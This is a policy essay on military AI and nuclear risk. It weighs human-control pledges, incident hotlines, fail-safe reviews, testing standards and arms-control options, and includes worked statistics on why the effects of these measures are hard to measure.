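The Biden-Xi statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's compliance. Inspectors who examined a launch system closely enough to confirm that a person controlled it would also learn how to attack it, and a software change could remove that control the next day. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes the agreement as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. The statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it allows AI to filter the warnings and draft the options that a leader uses to decide.

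Singer cites section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 as a call for a human in the loop, but the section is weaker than that may sound. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It sets no penalty, requires no reports and withholds no money. It also supports using AI in early-warning networks. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further and ban the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk's *S4784*.

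In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution does not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The newest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

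The understanding could in principle slow the pace of strikes if it applies to conventional war. But a commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets in the morning is "involved" in all 1,000 strikes. American policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person can meet that standard by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The United States could therefore keep to the understanding without changing anything it does.

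### Whether the pledges matter

Singer dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic". On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered handing the decision to AI anyway. The pattern of pledges supports the criticism, since the countries that have promised human control seem to be the ones least likely to abandon it. Russia, which may still operate Perimeter, has made no promise, and North Korea has its automatic-strike law.

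The usual reply is that the pledges don't take away any weapon a government wants to use and could lead to further agreements. They would also make it more embarrassing for a future president to adopt the American version of Perimeter that Lowther and McGiffin have proposed. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the talks about military AI followed two months later. The 2024 pledge may have led to these steps, but rapid progress in AI could have brought the two governments together without it.

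Launch pledges could do harm if leaders treat them as a solution. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it becomes unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments or have too little time to decide without them.

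Negotiating time is scarce too. The United States and China last discussed limiting nuclear weapons in November 2023, and China declined to hold follow-up talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A pledge that takes an afternoon to negotiate is a good use of a summit, but one that takes years probably isn't.

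Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, and has started a project to find ones that China and the United States might both accept. It argues that concern about AI has created momentum that traditional arms control lacks. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years despite the rapid pace of AI research. The private sector's role could also help, because companies' testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

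### Reviews, incident channels and testing

A fail-safe review is an independent check for ways a nuclear system could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews regularly and to include AI in them. With a neural network, reviewers cannot safely assume, as they could in older reviews, that the system behaves largely as its designers intended or that engineers can test it adequately.

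A state benefits from reviewing its own systems even if its rivals do nothing. After a training exercise caused the false alarm of 1979, the United States built a separate test facility so engineers would not have to run exercises on live warning computers. A review today might check whether new software combines satellite and radar data before officers see them, which would make it harder to check one sensor against the other. The European Leadership Network's *From Risk to Reduction* includes a proposal for France and Britain to carry out fail-safe reviews individually or together. The results would mostly stay secret, so a rival would have to trust that any improvement was real.

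Incident channels address the risk that an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. American and Chinese experts warn of this risk in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

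A government can easily check a hotline by calling to see whether anyone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The caller also has to be believable. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a drone attack was deliberate. If 80% of deliberate attackers would call to say it was an accident, and 95% of governments whose drones had malfunctioned would do the same, the call lowers the chance only to 46%. If the other side instead grounds all its drones in the area, which 80% of innocent governments would do but only 10% of attackers, the chance falls to 11%.

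Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents in *AI and International Stability* (2021), drawing on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet warships operating close together. States could agree in advance, for example, on how far drones must stay from crewed ships and on what to do after losing control of one. A rival could check much of this by watching the drones, without seeing their software. The agreement would help most with accidents in a tense peacetime standoff, because once two states were fighting, another drone attack would not seem unusual.

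Testing standards cover more kinds of military AI, but the American ones are slow. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to have a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Software used by a few dozen missile-warning officers could therefore escape the required assessment, although its mistakes would matter more than those of a widely used office assistant.

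Armed forces already have a reason to test, because they want weapons that work, so the standard only adds the tests that a military in a hurry would skip. The Pentagon shows signs of hurry, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins". Another part of the 2026 act requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress can use these notices to track how often the department does so, but neither China nor the United States has a comparable way to check the other's software.

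Fujimoto and Benz explain why verifying AI is harder than verifying missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No similar measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely in war. Fujimoto and Benz think that it may be too early for AI arms control and that countries could start with confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed reductions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) suggests that nuclear states could begin by telling each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

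### Limits on money and on tracking

A cap on military AI spending would affect most of the routes to nuclear war, but only weakly. China publishes no figure for its military AI spending, and a government could evade the cap by moving the work to a civilian company or calling it general computing. Governments might also spend the savings on other weapons. In the invented crisis described earlier, the risk of nuclear war was 3% with AI, 2.2% with other weapons of equal military value and 1% with neither. In that example, a cap would cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points if the states bought the other weapons instead, and by two points only if they did not replace the AI at all.

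A ban on using AI to track nuclear forces would address the danger more directly. But states would have to give up a capability they are trying to acquire, and they could not easily prove that they had given it up. The same satellite pictures and software can be used to follow a launcher or to count launchers when checking compliance with a treaty. New START depended on such monitoring and prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites. A state could prove that it wasn't following a particular launcher only by revealing everything it could see.

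Limits on hardware are more practical. Two navies could each agree to keep submarine-hunting drones out of the waters where the other's missile submarines patrol. Each would have a fair chance of finding drones in its own patrol waters, and software is of little use for finding submarines without sensors nearby. Such zones would suit Russia and China, which keep their submarines close to home. The United States would gain less, because its submarines are already safe in the open ocean.

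### Measures that are not about AI

Ending launch on warning, the plan to fire before incoming missiles land, would reduce the danger from false alarms whether the cause was AI, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds. In the earlier simplified fault tree, the yearly risk of a launch on a false alarm was 0.04%. If AI halved the number of false alarms, the risk would fall to 0.02%. If ending launch on warning instead made leaders a tenth as likely to launch on a false alarm, the risk would fall to 0.004%. These numbers are invented, but a change of posture could plausibly reduce the risk more than better software would.

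A rival could not verify a change that existed only in a war plan. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be easier to confirm, but moving them back in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Russia might also refuse to do this because it relies more than the United States does on land-based missiles, which it could lose if it waited to launch them.

Singer would start arms control with hypersonic missiles. Limits on these would be fairly easy to verify, because other countries can observe flight tests, and Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors in 2019 under New START. The benefit of limits is more doubtful, because gliders are no faster than ballistic missiles flown on low trajectories and may make retaliation more certain.

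Limits on missile defence would address an objection that Russia and China have raised for years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Satellites could detect large radars and launch sites, so large-scale cheating would have been difficult. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and now plans Golden Dome, a major missile defence programme that it would have to abandon to accept similar limits.

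A successor to New START could also limit the threat from AI tracking by capping warheads, without mentioning AI. On the earlier figures, an attack on 100 launchers that could drive off-road would take almost three times as many warheads as New START allowed. Better tracking would weaken this protection, but inspectors can at least count warheads.

The politics are difficult. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In Shenzhen, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the joint statement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United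 States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins talks, which was a small sign of flexibility.

The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed expected a New START successor and limits on AI in nuclear command to reduce the risk by about the same amount. Traditional measures work against several causes of war, and inspectors know how to check many of these measures, but AI measures may be easier to agree on. Governments could pursue both a hotline for AI incidents and a warhead treaty, but the hotline would be a poor substitute for the treaty.

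### Why counting wars cannot show what works

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and an AI policy cuts it by a tenth, to 0.9%. To detect the difference from wars alone, researchers would need to observe the world for T years without the policy and another T years with it:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ is the yearly rate of war without the policy and λ₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula treats wars as a Poisson process, in which they happen independently and at a constant average rate. With rates of 0.01 and 0.009,

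T = 7.84 × 0.019 / 0.000001 ≈ 149,000 years

During that time there would be about 1,490 nuclear wars without the policy and 1,340 with it. Larger effects take less time to detect, but still far too long.

| Reduction in risk | Years needed under each policy if the yearly risk is 1% | If the yearly risk is 0.2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 149,000 | 745,000 |
| 20% | 35,000 | 176,000 |
| 50% | 4,700 | 23,500 |

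The 0.2% column is close to the yearly risk implied by the experts' answers in the 2024 survey. Both columns are optimistic because they depend on nothing else changing for thousands of years and on civilisation recovering quickly enough after each war for people to keep counting.

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war in the 81 years since 1945. The chance of going that long without nuclear use would be 44% if the risk were 1% a year, and 48% if it were 0.9%. Another decade without nuclear use after an AI agreement would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the agreement had helped.

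### How far the answer depends on guesses

The simplest way to estimate a policy's effect is to multiply the share of the risk of nuclear war that would disappear without military AI by the share of that AI-related risk that the policy would remove.

| AI-related share of the risk | Policy removes 10% of it | Removes 30% | Removes 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
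| 40% | 4% | 12% | 20% |

All nine results are defensible with current evidence, and the largest is 40 times the smallest. The range is even wider in absolute terms. If the total risk is 0.05% a year, the smallest reduction prevents one war every 400,000 years. If the total risk is 1% a year, the largest prevents one war every 500 years.

The estimated reduction in risk is even smaller if states replace the AI with something else. In the crisis example, 60% of the danger that AI added remained when the countries bought other weapons instead. A policy that seemed to reduce the total risk by 10% would then reduce it by only 4%.

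A policy that only slightly reduces the risk of nuclear war could still be worthwhile. If a nuclear war would kill 10 million people, preventing one every 400,000 years would save an average of 25 lives a year. That would easily justify a phone line or a sentence in a joint statement, but it would be a weak reason to give up a system that makes false alarms rarer. The calculation also assumes that the policy does no harm. A ban that kept good software out of early warning could raise the risk of war, and the table doesn't include that possibility.

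### What could be measured instead

False alarms are common enough to count. American warning systems produced about 98 serious ones a year around 1980. At that rate, by the same formula, it would take about six months under each policy to detect a halving and about 15 years to detect a 10% reduction. More dangerous alarms are rarer, and if only two a year reached senior commanders, detecting a halving would take about 24 years. Governments would also have to give researchers access to the records, which are usually secret.

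Exercises can show whether AI gives leaders more time to decide. Suppose the time a president has left varies between exercises with a standard deviation of three minutes. About 16 exercises with new warning software and 16 without it would be enough to detect an average gain of three minutes, while detecting a gain of one minute would take about 140 of each. This measure could be misleading if participants used the extra time to plan an attack instead of checking the warning, so observers should record how they used it.

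Researchers can also test how often officers accept a wrong recommendation. The West Point cadets followed bad advice about 8% of the time. Researchers would need about 550 trials with bad advice in each group to find out whether training had cut that to 4%, or more if the same officers took part repeatedly. Airport scanners sometimes show security staff false images of weapons to test them during their normal work. Warning centres should not do this on live systems, given what happened in 1979. They could use separate simulators, but the officers would then know that no real missiles were coming.

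Compliance is the easiest thing to measure. Congress can count waivers and missed testing deadlines, and governments can record how quickly their counterparts answer a test call. These figures show whether officials are carrying out a policy, but a military could pass every review and still frighten a rival by getting better at tracking its forces.

Forecasters can estimate the risk of war with and without a policy, but the difference may not be due to the policy. If they predict a 0.8% risk with an AI agreement and 1.2% without one, much of the gap could come from the better relations that made an agreement possible. Williams and colleagues asked participants to exclude such effects, but nobody can check how well they did so. Only one of the two futures will happen, so the forecast for the other can never be tested. Forecasts about nearer events, such as whether a hotline will go unanswered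 in the next crisis, would at least show which forecasters deserve attention.

Researchers can combine measurements of separate steps to estimate a relative change in risk, even when they don't know the original risk. Suppose new warning software halves the number of false alarms, but experiments show that officers are 50% more likely to accept the ones that remain. The number reaching the president would fall by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If presidents treated those warnings as they did before, the risk of war from false alarms would also fall by 25%. If false alarms accounted for a tenth of all nuclear risk, the total would fall by 2.5%, and if they accounted for half, by 12.5%. Researchers could test the 25% figure with experiments and records, but they would still have to use judgment to decide what share of nuclear risk comes from false alarms.
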